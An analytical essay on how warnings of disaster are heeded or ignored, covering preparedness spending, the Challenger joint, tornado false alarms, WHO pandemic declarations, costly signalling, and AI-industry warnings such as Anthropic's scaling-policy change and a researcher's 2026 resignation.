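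Disaster relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points there for the president's party. Healy and Malhotra separately estimated, based on a 1% rise in relief spending nationwide, that one extra vote cost roughly $27,000. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about sixteen times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

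Yet preparedness appeared to be an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra dollar spent on it prevented $7.37 of damage in the next election cycle alone and about $15 over time. Given the standard error they report, the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $2 to $13, and the second would rise or fall with it. Both figures are also averages, so the next dollar would prevent less damage if the government funded its best projects first.

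Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded direct payments to individuals. Relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Short-sightedness does not explain this well. The results were similar when the analysis covered only spending in the last year before an election, and voters ignored preparedness projects even if these began and ended within one presidential term.

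Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do want prevention. In two national surveys, most people preferred it to relief, even after hearing arguments for relief and when prevention meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. American ballot measures to fund prevention also pass about as often as other measures. Presidents get no credit for prevention, possibly because relief follows a disaster already in the news, while few people hear about a strengthened levee. Gilens and his colleagues also cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

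Both findings could easily be true. Researchers describe a policy to survey respondents before asking their opinion of it, which doesn't happen in an election. The surveys did not use random samples, though, and respondents give up nothing by favouring prevention when the candidates are hypothetical. The election results remain the better evidence, and they suggest that a politician can expect very little reward from voters for quietly heeding a warning. If voters don't reward prevention because they lack information, governments could publish what their projects cost and the damage they prevented. A legislature could also reserve a fixed share of disaster money for preparedness, so that supporters don't have to argue for it every year.

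### Acting before it is too late

SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter's book, in which he lists ordinary causes of surprise, including procrastination and decisions delayed by internal disagreement. He adds that people tend not to act decisively until they are certain the moment has come, and by then they have usually missed it.

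The shuttle's managers had waited in this way for years. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. After a flight in 1985 showed damage to a backup seal, Mulloy placed a formal "launch constraint" on later flights, meaning that they should not go ahead until the problem was resolved. But he could also waive the constraint, and did so for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the official at the top of the launch decision chain, knew about the constraint or the waivers.

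### How six good steps make a poor record

Failures like these can produce a low response rate even if no warning backfires and each step usually succeeds. Suppose each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. A warning would then get through all six about 26% of the time (0.8⁶), and decision-makers would fail to act on nearly three out of four sound warnings.

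That low rate would not be evidence against issuing warnings. If the same decision-makers would have acted in 5% of cases without warnings, the warnings made action five times as likely. Staying silent also would not fix any of the steps.

How much a fix helps depends on which step is weak. If five steps succeed 90% of the time and one only 20%, about 12% of warnings get through. Making the five good steps perfect would raise that to just 20%, while improving the weak one to 60% would raise it to 35%. Clearer charts might have persuaded Mulloy, but they couldn't have helped with Aldrich, who didn't know there was a dispute.

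### What designers owe

The person who gives a warning can usually improve only its content and timing. The other repairs are up to system architects, meaning the people who build hazardous technology and those who design the channels that carry warnings. They can carry out most of their own duties before any particular warning arrives.

One change is to agree on thresholds for action in advance. Mulloy reasonably complained about a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and writing the rule a year earlier would have addressed his complaint. A usable threshold needs a measurable quantity, a level that triggers action, a required action, a deadline and a rule for who may grant exceptions. The launch constraint on the shuttle had most of these features, but the manager responsible for the boosters could waive it without his superiors finding out. Exceptions should expire and should require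 approval from someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. Thresholds work less well for new dangers, because nobody may know yet what to measure, and people who watch one number can miss a danger that doesn't affect it.

Designers should also name one person who has to answer each warning. Schelling's list of the causes of surprise includes contingencies that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of". In 1941 the US Army and Navy had separate commands, so Blum and Paté-Cornell had to invent a single decision-maker for their model. American transport safety has a better arrangement. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but when it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give detailed reasons for any refusal.

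Officials should publish their reasons for rejecting a warning wherever secrecy rules allow, since they will find it harder to rely on a bad reason if outsiders can read it. A public file of warnings and replies would also give researchers the unbiased list they need to count fairly how many warnings are heeded.

People inside an organisation often see a danger first, and they need a way to report it without risking their jobs. Aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots and controllers can confidentially report mistakes and near misses to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. This works partly because NASA has no power to punish pilots.

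Internal reports are of limited use when the organisation that wants a project also judges its safety. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, points out that American regulators often step in when a private activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. But in 2000 a government laboratory started a particle collider after one risk model had put the chance of destroying the Earth at no more than 1 in 10,000. That figure was an upper limit, not an estimate, and the scientists who wrote the safety report later changed it to 1 in 100,000. But in the first version of the report, which the laboratory had commissioned, they called the margin of error comfortable. Johnson wants courts to hear challenges to such experiments. Judges know much less physics than the laboratory's scientists, which is a serious drawback, but their careers don't depend on the experiment.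 The same reasoning supports using outside evaluators, as long as the organisation under review can't choose what they see or dismiss them for an unwelcome answer.

### Codes, a letter and the law

Professional codes put part of the duty to warn on individuals, though they can't restore the job of an engineer who loses it by speaking up. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, requires engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life, the engineer must notify their employer and any other appropriate authority. This is more than Boisjoly thought he owed, as he saw no point in going further once managers had heard him out. The Association for Computing Machinery's code for computing professionals also states that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do nothing about a risk, but that careless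 reports can themselves cause harm.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had dropped exit terms under which former staff who criticised it could lose shares they had already earned. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it mainly covers reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them did not yet involve breaking the law. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against employees who go public with confidential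 information about risks after other channels have failed.

California has since turned part of this into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the most advanced AI developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. It covers them when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. The danger must arise from a catastrophic risk, such as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but the company need not have broken any law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, which comes close to requiring them to answer.

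The act does not go as far as the letter. It does not protect employees whose jobs have nothing to do with safety, even if they discover something alarming, and it does not cover going to a newspaper. The European Union's whistleblower directive does protect people who speak out publicly, provided that the authorities have failed to act on a report or the person has good grounds to think the public is in imminent danger. But the directive applies to breaches of the EU's AI Act, so it offers less protection to an employee who fears something the law does not yet forbid.

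### A promise to stop

AI companies have also tried to bind themselves with thresholds. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, which was an unusually clear advance statement of what evidence would make a developer stop.

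Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. As Semafor reported that month, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on regular Risk Reports.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will carry on and set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. When the company wrote the first version, it had hoped governments would impose similar rules on everyone, but they had not. It also said the science of testing models was less clear-cut than the policy had assumed, so it was often hard to show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

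Critics replied that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a pledge that gives way to it offers rivals and governments little evidence of what the company will do under pressure. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thought some of the changes made sense but worried that, without a fixed point at which work has to stop, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

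Competition is a strong argument against one company pausing alone, because the benefit of a pause depends on what the others do, but it is a weaker argument for leaving the decision to the company's own judgment. Anthropic could have promised to pause whenever named competitors accepted the same terms, with an outside body deciding whether a model had reached the threshold for a pause. By its own account in August 2026, the company has paused some risky training since the pledge ended, but outsiders can no longer work out beforehand when a pause is due.

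Anthropic was more open than the shuttle programme, since it announced the change, while Mulloy's superiors never learned of his six waivers. In both cases, though, the people who set the limit could also lift it, and they were under pressure to keep going. A threshold that an outside authority enforces on all competitors would remove most of that pressure, but no single company can create one.

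## False alarms and the loss of trust

Anyone who decides when to raise an alarm can miss a disaster or issue a false alarm. Warning on weaker evidence means fewer missed disasters but more false alarms, and waiting for stronger evidence has the opposite effect. Better instruments and theories can reduce both kinds of mistake.

American tornado warnings provide an example of each. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) found that forecasters gave advance warning of 26% of tornadoes in 1986 and 70% in 2011. The share of false alarms fell slowly over the same period, so forecasting had improved. In 2012 the weather service shortened its standard warnings and apparently began trying harder to avoid false alarms. False alarms became less common, but by 2016 forecasters were giving advance warning of only half of all tornadoes,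 with the sharpest decline for weak ones.

### When an alarm is worth answering

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. As in the Pearl Harbor model, acting is worthwhile on average when the chance of the event exceeds C/D, the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable, in which a shepherd boy raises false alarms until the villagers stop coming, and then a real wolf attacks the flock. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and that a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. C is then $60 and D is $600, so the villagers should run whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. They would do better by running than by staying at home even if nearly nine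 in ten of their trips were for nothing. A high share of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that a warning system is bad.

This sum assumes that the villagers respond to the tenth cry as readily as to the first. If false alarms make them less willing to come, each one does further harm, which is the L in the formula for the value of a warning. Roulston and Smith work out how a forecaster should respond in a simple case. They assume that every forecast probability from 0% to 100% is equally common, that acting costs almost nothing, and that the share of people who comply equals the probability above which the forecaster warns. If the forecaster warns only when the chance is above 60%, for example, 60% of people comply.

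Under the ordinary rule, a forecaster should warn at almost any probability when acting costs almost nothing, but in this model nobody would listen to a forecaster who did. Everyone would listen to one who warned only when certain, but those warnings would be very rare. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, at which warnings prevent roughly 38% of the expected loss. At the time, the British weather service was using a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high unless false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings. However, Roulston and Smith invented the compliance curve for illustration, and they say that nobody knows much about the real one.

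### What people do after false tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are a good place to look for a cry-wolf effect, because most of them are false. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) puts the share at 74% over the previous five years, and *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports a similar national average of 75%. A warning counts as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force, so some "false" warnings are followed by a tornado a few miles away.

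The most worrying result comes from casualty records. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States where different shares of warnings were false alarms. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They estimated that false alarms and short notice do about equal harm. In their view, the weather service could not have saved lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

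Casualty figures do not show whether the victims had ignored a warning, but Trainor and colleagues asked people directly what they had done. They telephoned 804 people after 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of each event. For each additional ten percentage points in a county's share of false alarms, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. They thought this was the first direct statistical evidence of the link, and they urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

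Lim and colleagues ran four online surveys of about 4,000 residents of the southeastern states, where tornadoes kill the most Americans. They found that neither a county's actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people had acted on a warning. Of the respondents, 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, though 44% said it would make them more critical.

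### Why the results differ

Chance alone does not easily explain the disagreement, because the two surveys' estimates of the effect do not quite overlap when their margins of error are taken at face value. But both surveys are less informative than their size suggests. The 804 people in the telephone survey lived in only 17 places, each with a single false-alarm figure and its own storm. If people in a few of these places stayed put because the storm looked weak, that could look like a cry-wolf effect in the analysis. The response rate was also just 11%, and 31% of respondents were over 65.

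The southeastern surveys have nearly the opposite problem. The average respondent lived in a county where about 87% of warnings had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. The effect of false alarms is hard to detect among people whose warnings have almost all been false, because all of them may have become less responsive, or none.

People also have little idea how often the warnings are wrong. Lim's respondents guessed 39% on average, and their guesses did not correlate with the actual rate in their county. In the telephone survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10. If the true rate affects what people do, it must do so through something other than a conscious estimate, such as a vague memory of having taken shelter unnecessarily. Or places with many false alarms may differ in some other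 way that makes people less likely to take shelter.

Studies of what people believe about false alarms contradict each other even more directly. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, cite a survey of 640 undergraduates in which the odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1% for each percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate a student perceived. In the southeastern surveys, the odds rose by about 1%. One possible reason is that sheltering can also affect how many false alarms people perceive, since someone who goes to the basement at every warning has more chances to notice when nothing happens.

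People also disagree about what "false alarm" means. When Trainor and colleagues asked, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% described a warning that should not have been given. Others thought of a siren going off by accident. A reasonable warning that does not come true may do less harm than a faulty siren. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, alarms have sounded falsely so often that nobody now joins the mayor at the evacuation site, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*.

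In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) describe a more plausible way for warning errors to lead to inaction. In a large regional survey, people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. Unlike the other two teams, Ripberger and colleagues found that people's actual experience of warnings partly explained how accurate they thought the system was. But the warning in the survey was hypothetical, and what people say they would do may not predict what they do in a real storm.

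The evidence favors a modest cry-wolf effect. The casualty study is the strongest evidence for it. It shows that more people die where false alarms are common, but it doesn't show that the public has stopped listening to warnings. Missed tornadoes also damage trust, so forecasters can't protect it just by withholding warnings.

### Saying how likely it is

Experiments can avoid some of these problems, because the researcher decides who receives the false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students run an imaginary company that salts roads. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice on whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was above 20%. Different groups received advice based on different thresholds, and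 between 53% and 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms.

Students made worse decisions at both ends of this range. They trusted the advice less at the high end, and at the low end the computer recommended salting so rarely that it missed 11 of the 18 frosts. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions.

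Lim and colleagues list this experiment among the evidence against a cry-wolf effect, presumably because a small cut in false alarms did not help. LeClerc and Joslyn, who ran it, claim it as the first significant evidence for the effect from a controlled experiment on weather decisions, but call the effect moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Both descriptions are fair, because the range of false-alarm rates was narrow and the effect appeared mainly at its upper end.

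Giving a probability also seems to help with tornado warnings. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments that compared the current warning, an outline on a map, with versions that gave the chance of a tornado. People who saw the probabilities understood the danger better and trusted the warning more, but color-coding caused several misunderstandings.

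Roulston and Smith argue more generally for giving probabilities. A forecaster who only says "take shelter" has to guess how much each listener would lose by sheltering and how many false alarms they will tolerate, while a forecast of "30%" leaves those judgments to the people affected. But people may take a low number as permission to do nothing. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, when the chance of frost was only just high enough to justify salting, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who did not.

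### How fast trust should fall

Some loss of trust after a false alarm is reasonable, and probability theory gives an idea of how much. Suppose a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be informative or useless. An informative source's alarms are false half the time, and a useless one's 90% of the time. The chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.5³, or 12.5%, if the source is informative, and 0.9³, or 72.9%, if it is useless. The listener's trust should therefore fall from 50% to

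0.125 / (0.125 + 0.729) ≈ 15%.

This is a steep fall, but the listener may still be right to act on the fourth alarm. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) applies the cost-loss rule to a person ordered to evacuate. In its model, the decision depends on the chance that the threat is real, given the order. Before any false alarms, the listener in the example should give an alarm a 30% chance of being true. After three, the figure is about 16% (0.146 × 0.5 + 0.854 × 0.1), which is still above the 10% at which Aesop's villagers should run. If running meant losing a fifth of what they could lose by staying, the threshold would be 20%, and they would be right to stop running after two false alarms.

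Now suppose that the source had said "there is a 10% chance" each time, while a rival said 1%. The listener begins with equal trust in the two figures, and again nothing happens three times. The chance of that is 0.9³, or 72.9%, if the source is right and 0.99³, or 97.0%, if the rival is. Trust in the source falls from 50% to only

0.729 / (0.729 + 0.970) ≈ 43%.

Trust would fall to 15% only after about eighteen non-events. It falls more slowly here because the source made a weaker claim. If the listener in the first example had known that an "alarm" meant a 10% chance, three quiet nights would not have been very surprising either.

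Unfortunately, stating a low probability protects cranks as well as experts from being discredited when a disaster doesn't happen. Someone who gives every imaginable disaster a 10% chance can be wrong for years before anyone has good grounds for saying so. The remedy is to check, over many forecasts, whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Weather forecasters make enough forecasts to be checked this way within months, but people who warn of rare disasters may not make enough comparable ones in a lifetime.

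### When a government is the audience

The tornado results for households are hard to apply to governments. A minister may face only one pandemic in a career, and can ask the forecaster to explain the reasoning before deciding. Acting is also far more burdensome than spending an hour in the basement, so C/D may be higher. Officials who act on a false alarm can expect public criticism, as can the body that raised it.

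The World Health Organization (WHO) was criticised after it declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009. The illness was mild in most people, and governments ended up with large amounts of vaccine they did not need. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators, complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear. Some critics also suspected the motives of WHO advisers with ties to drug companies. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it faulted the WHO for having no consistent measure of the pandemic's severity.

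The WHO's declaration of an H1N1 pandemic in 2009 was technically correct, because its definition of a pandemic was based on how widely a virus had spread, and this one had spread around the world. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and researchers later estimated the true number in the first year at between 150,000 and 575,000. But many people had taken "pandemic" to mean something comparable to the influenza of 1918, which killed tens of millions. A warning that comes true can still damage the warner's credibility if the audience understood it to mean something worse.

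Five years later the WHO had the opposite problem when it was slow to declare an emergency over Ebola. At the end of March 2014 the medical charity Doctors Without Borders called the outbreak in West Africa unprecedented, and in June it said the epidemic was out of control. The WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. An independent panel commissioned by the WHO later called the delay unjustifiable.

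The criticism of 2009 may have made the WHO more reluctant to warn about Ebola, which would fit the finding of Caviola and colleagues that people hold back for fear of blame. But the evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has shown that the criticism was decisive. Internal documents that the Associated Press published in 2015 show officials worrying that a declaration would anger the affected countries, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. The WHO had also cut its emergency staff, and earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small.

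If the cry-wolf effect did play a part, it worked differently from the one in the fable. The WHO, having been punished for its last alarm, would have raised its threshold for sounding another. Governments still listened to the WHO, and once it declared the emergency they sent money, doctors and eventually troops, although by then they could see for themselves how bad things were. A change in the warner's threshold would not show up in surveys of the public, and it matters more when a few official bodies issue most of the warnings.

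### Warnings that no one can live to confirm

A tornado forecaster who has lost trust can win it back. In the first calculation, one correct alarm after the three false ones would raise the listener's trust from 15% to 46%. Someone who warns of human extinction cannot regain trust this way, because nobody would survive to see the warning confirmed. Everyone alive to judge such warnings has never seen one come true, however reliable the warners were.

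Humanity's survival can be evidence against a prediction of extinction, even though nobody could have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after all fifty marksmen in a firing squad have fired. He could not have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, if somebody had said that humanity had a 90% chance of dying out last year, our survival would count heavily against that claim.

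Survival is much weaker evidence against a modest estimate. If one person puts the chance of extinction at 10% per decade and another at 1%, three quiet decades should lower a listener's trust in the first person only from 50% to 43%. A foolish estimate of this kind could go unrefuted for the rest of the warner's life. Audiences therefore need another way to judge extinction warnings, such as whether the warner's theory also predicts smaller events that people can check. Small accidents are useful for this, though some people fear that a series of minor AI incidents would dull the reaction to a serious one.

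Trust may also matter more when disasters are rare. Sawada and colleagues simulated a thousand years of floods in a society whose trust in warnings rises after a correct forecast and falls after a mistake. When high levees made floods rare, memories of the last one faded, forecasters had fewer chances to prove themselves, and preparation depended more on trust in them. The simulation assumes the cry-wolf effect, so it cannot show that the effect exists. But an extinction warning is the extreme case of a warning about a rare disaster, because its audience has no earlier event to remember.

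Roulston and Smith's calculations suggest that waiting for near-certainty before issuing a warning would not help much. When people are very intolerant of false alarms and high-probability forecasts are very rare, even the best warning threshold lowers the expected cost by less than 5% compared with the ordinary cost-loss rule. This is because such people respond only when the forecaster is almost sure, which hardly ever happens.

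### Predictions with dates

A warning with a date is easier to check, and so easier to discredit. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The decade's famines were terrible but killed far fewer people than that, partly because farmers in Asia and Latin America adopted new varieties of wheat and rice.

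When a disaster doesn't happen, someone who warned of it can sometimes reply that people prevented it, and the review of 88 alleged false alarms found real dangers that critics had dismissed as scares. Ehrlich could not easily give this reply because he had written that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". If better crops prevented them, he was also wrong that it was too late to do so. If he had said that hundreds of millions might starve unless farmers grew much more food, the same harvests would have been consistent with his warning.

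How much trust a warning loses when nothing happens also depends on how confident it was. Suppose one person says that a disaster is 90% likely within five years, and a rival says 1%. If five years pass without a disaster, a listener who began with equal trust in both should now think the first person has about a 9% chance of being right. If the first person had instead predicted a 50% chance within twenty years, with the same risk each year, the forecast would have implied an 84% chance of no disaster in the first five. The listener's trust should then fall only to about 46% after five quiet years, and to about 34% after twenty.

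People who repeat a forecast often mistake its median date for a firm prediction. Someone whose median date for a disaster is 2040 thinks there is a 50% chance that it will come later or never, but a headline may give 2040 as the year it will happen. If 2040 passes without the disaster, the audience will count a failed prediction, although the forecaster thought this outcome was as likely as not. Forecasters who keep postponing the date deserve more suspicion. An honest forecaster may well change a date after learning something new, but if the date becomes a year later every year, the forecasts contain little information about when the disaster will come.

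When a catastrophe doesn't happen by the predicted date, people who had nothing to do with the prediction can also lose credibility. Critics of environmentalists still bring up the famines Ehrlich predicted when other scientists warn about other dangers. The L in the formula should therefore include the credibility that others who give warnings lose, even though that loss mostly doesn't affect the person who chose the date.

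## Who gives the warning

People may discount a warning because earlier ones were false or because the speaker would profit from being believed. A pump company's warning that a river will flood is weaker evidence than the same warning from an estate agent trying to sell a house on the riverbank.

Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a message can convey when speaker and listener want different things. In a simple version of their model, the level of a danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only an expert can see it. The official who sets precautions wants them to match the danger, but the expert always wants them 10 points higher.

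The expert can't credibly report the exact level of danger. If the official believed every number, the expert would say 50 after seeing 40. The official would learn to subtract 10, the expert would add more, and the numbers would soon mean nothing. A vaguer message can still work. Suppose the expert says "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above, and the official responds with the middle of each range, 15 or 65. An expert who sees exactly 30 wants precautions of 40, which is equally far from both, so the expert gains nothing by lying at any level above or below 30. With a gap of 10 points, no finer set of messages works. If the gap is 25 points or more, the official should ignore the expert completely, even though the expert knows the exact level of danger.

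Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a listener who doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy. An enemy has reason to build trust by telling the truth about small matters, then lie when a lot is at stake. A record of accurate minor warnings is therefore some evidence that the speaker can be trusted, but it is weaker evidence when the next warning is about something much bigger.

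### Warnings that cost something

A warning carries more weight if the speaker has to give something up to send it, provided that people who believe in the danger are more willing to pay than people who don't. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. An insider whose employer benefits from the warning would give it with a chance of 80% if the danger is real and 60% if it is not. Hearing it should raise the listener's estimate to only

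(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 13%.

Another insider would have to resign to give the same warning, and would do so with a chance of 30% if the danger is real and 3% if it is not. The listener's estimate should then rise to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.03) ≈ 53%.

An official who should act when the chance of danger is above 20% would ignore the first insider and act on the second. The first insider's warning is only 1.3 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, while the second insider's resignation is 10 times as likely. It would take about eight insiders like the first to match one resignation, and they would have to reach their views independently, which colleagues seldom do. If the second insider stays in the job, the official's estimate falls only to about 7%, because most people in that position would keep quiet even if the danger were real.

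The 3% is the most doubtful number here. Giving up money shows that somebody is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. If sincere mistakes raised the 3% to 15%, the resignation would raise the listener's estimate only to 18%. The calculation also assumes that the listener had this particular insider in mind beforehand, whereas the public hears from whoever happens to resign. If 100 insiders each have a 3% chance of resigning over a danger that isn't real, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. One resignation in a large industry is therefore weak evidence, and the number of resignations is much more informative.

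### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from huge amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic that year because of its reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

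*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but did not say it was fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared the race would force companies to cut corners.

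According to Mills, he had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any shares. The shares that some reports say he gave up were therefore ones he would have owned two months later, and he still had equity in OpenAI. He also said he was leaving the industry, which probably meant giving up a large salary. But he became famous within a day, which some people would value highly. His warning was not a perfect costly signal, but he gave up much more to make it than an executive gives up to do an interview.

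Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The second statement is much harder to read as a boast about the product than the first. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. The three researchers' support confirms that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs fairly, but it does less to show that those beliefs are right, because all three worked for the same company and had presumably seen much of the same evidence.

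The post had over 115 million views by the next evening and more than 150 million by 10 September. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. Leike had been far more senior than Coxon, so seniority can't explain the difference. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become more willing to listen, since most Americans had turned against new data centers. He also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief seeming more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is weak evidence of whether Coxon was right.

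### Too little detail

Several journalists complained that Coxon had offered no evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders who had ignored signs of danger. She quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said that Coxon revealed no non-public information about either company and so was not really a whistleblower. Forlini thought Coxon's post was more likely to create anxiety than change, but she disagreed with critics who said it did more harm than good.

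This is a fair criticism, because a document that outsiders can check is useful whatever its source's motives. But Coxon's main complaint was about a race that everyone could already see, and a leaked email would not have added much. Forlini's complaint that Coxon proposed nothing beyond an appeal to fellow researchers is not quite fair. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, Coxon also discussed agreements between American companies on the pace of development and a possible temporary ban on improving models.

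Specific evidence can also be the riskiest thing for an insider to provide. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reports that in October 2026 three OpenAI researchers, who said the company had fired them, wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". If other employees share that fear, the lack of leaked documents is poor evidence that there is nothing to leak.

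The magazine Prospect objects to the deference interviewers show to insiders. It calls Coxon a junior researcher and quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Insiders know things outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave and what colleagues say privately. But training a model doesn't make anyone good at estimating the chance of human extinction, and no one has a record of forecasting it successfully.

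### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Some people explain AI executives' warnings more cynically. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies hoping for trillion-dollar stock market listings need investors to believe they have the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could kill everyone. A warning can work as advertising and still be sincere, and Serazio doesn't claim that the danger is invented. The investor Michael Burry is less charitable and suspects that executives are either hiding a slowdown in progress or raising their companies' valuations before going public, according to NDTV's *Trump Doesn't Understand AI, Says Godfather Of AI*.

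Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks AI companies' warnings are really aimed at regulators. In his view, the companies talk about future catastrophes to draw attention away from present harms and to suggest that only they can control what they have built. He notes that tobacco companies asked for more research when they faced regulation, and that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. He adds that in March 2023 some executives called for a moratorium on new models, and none of them kept to it.

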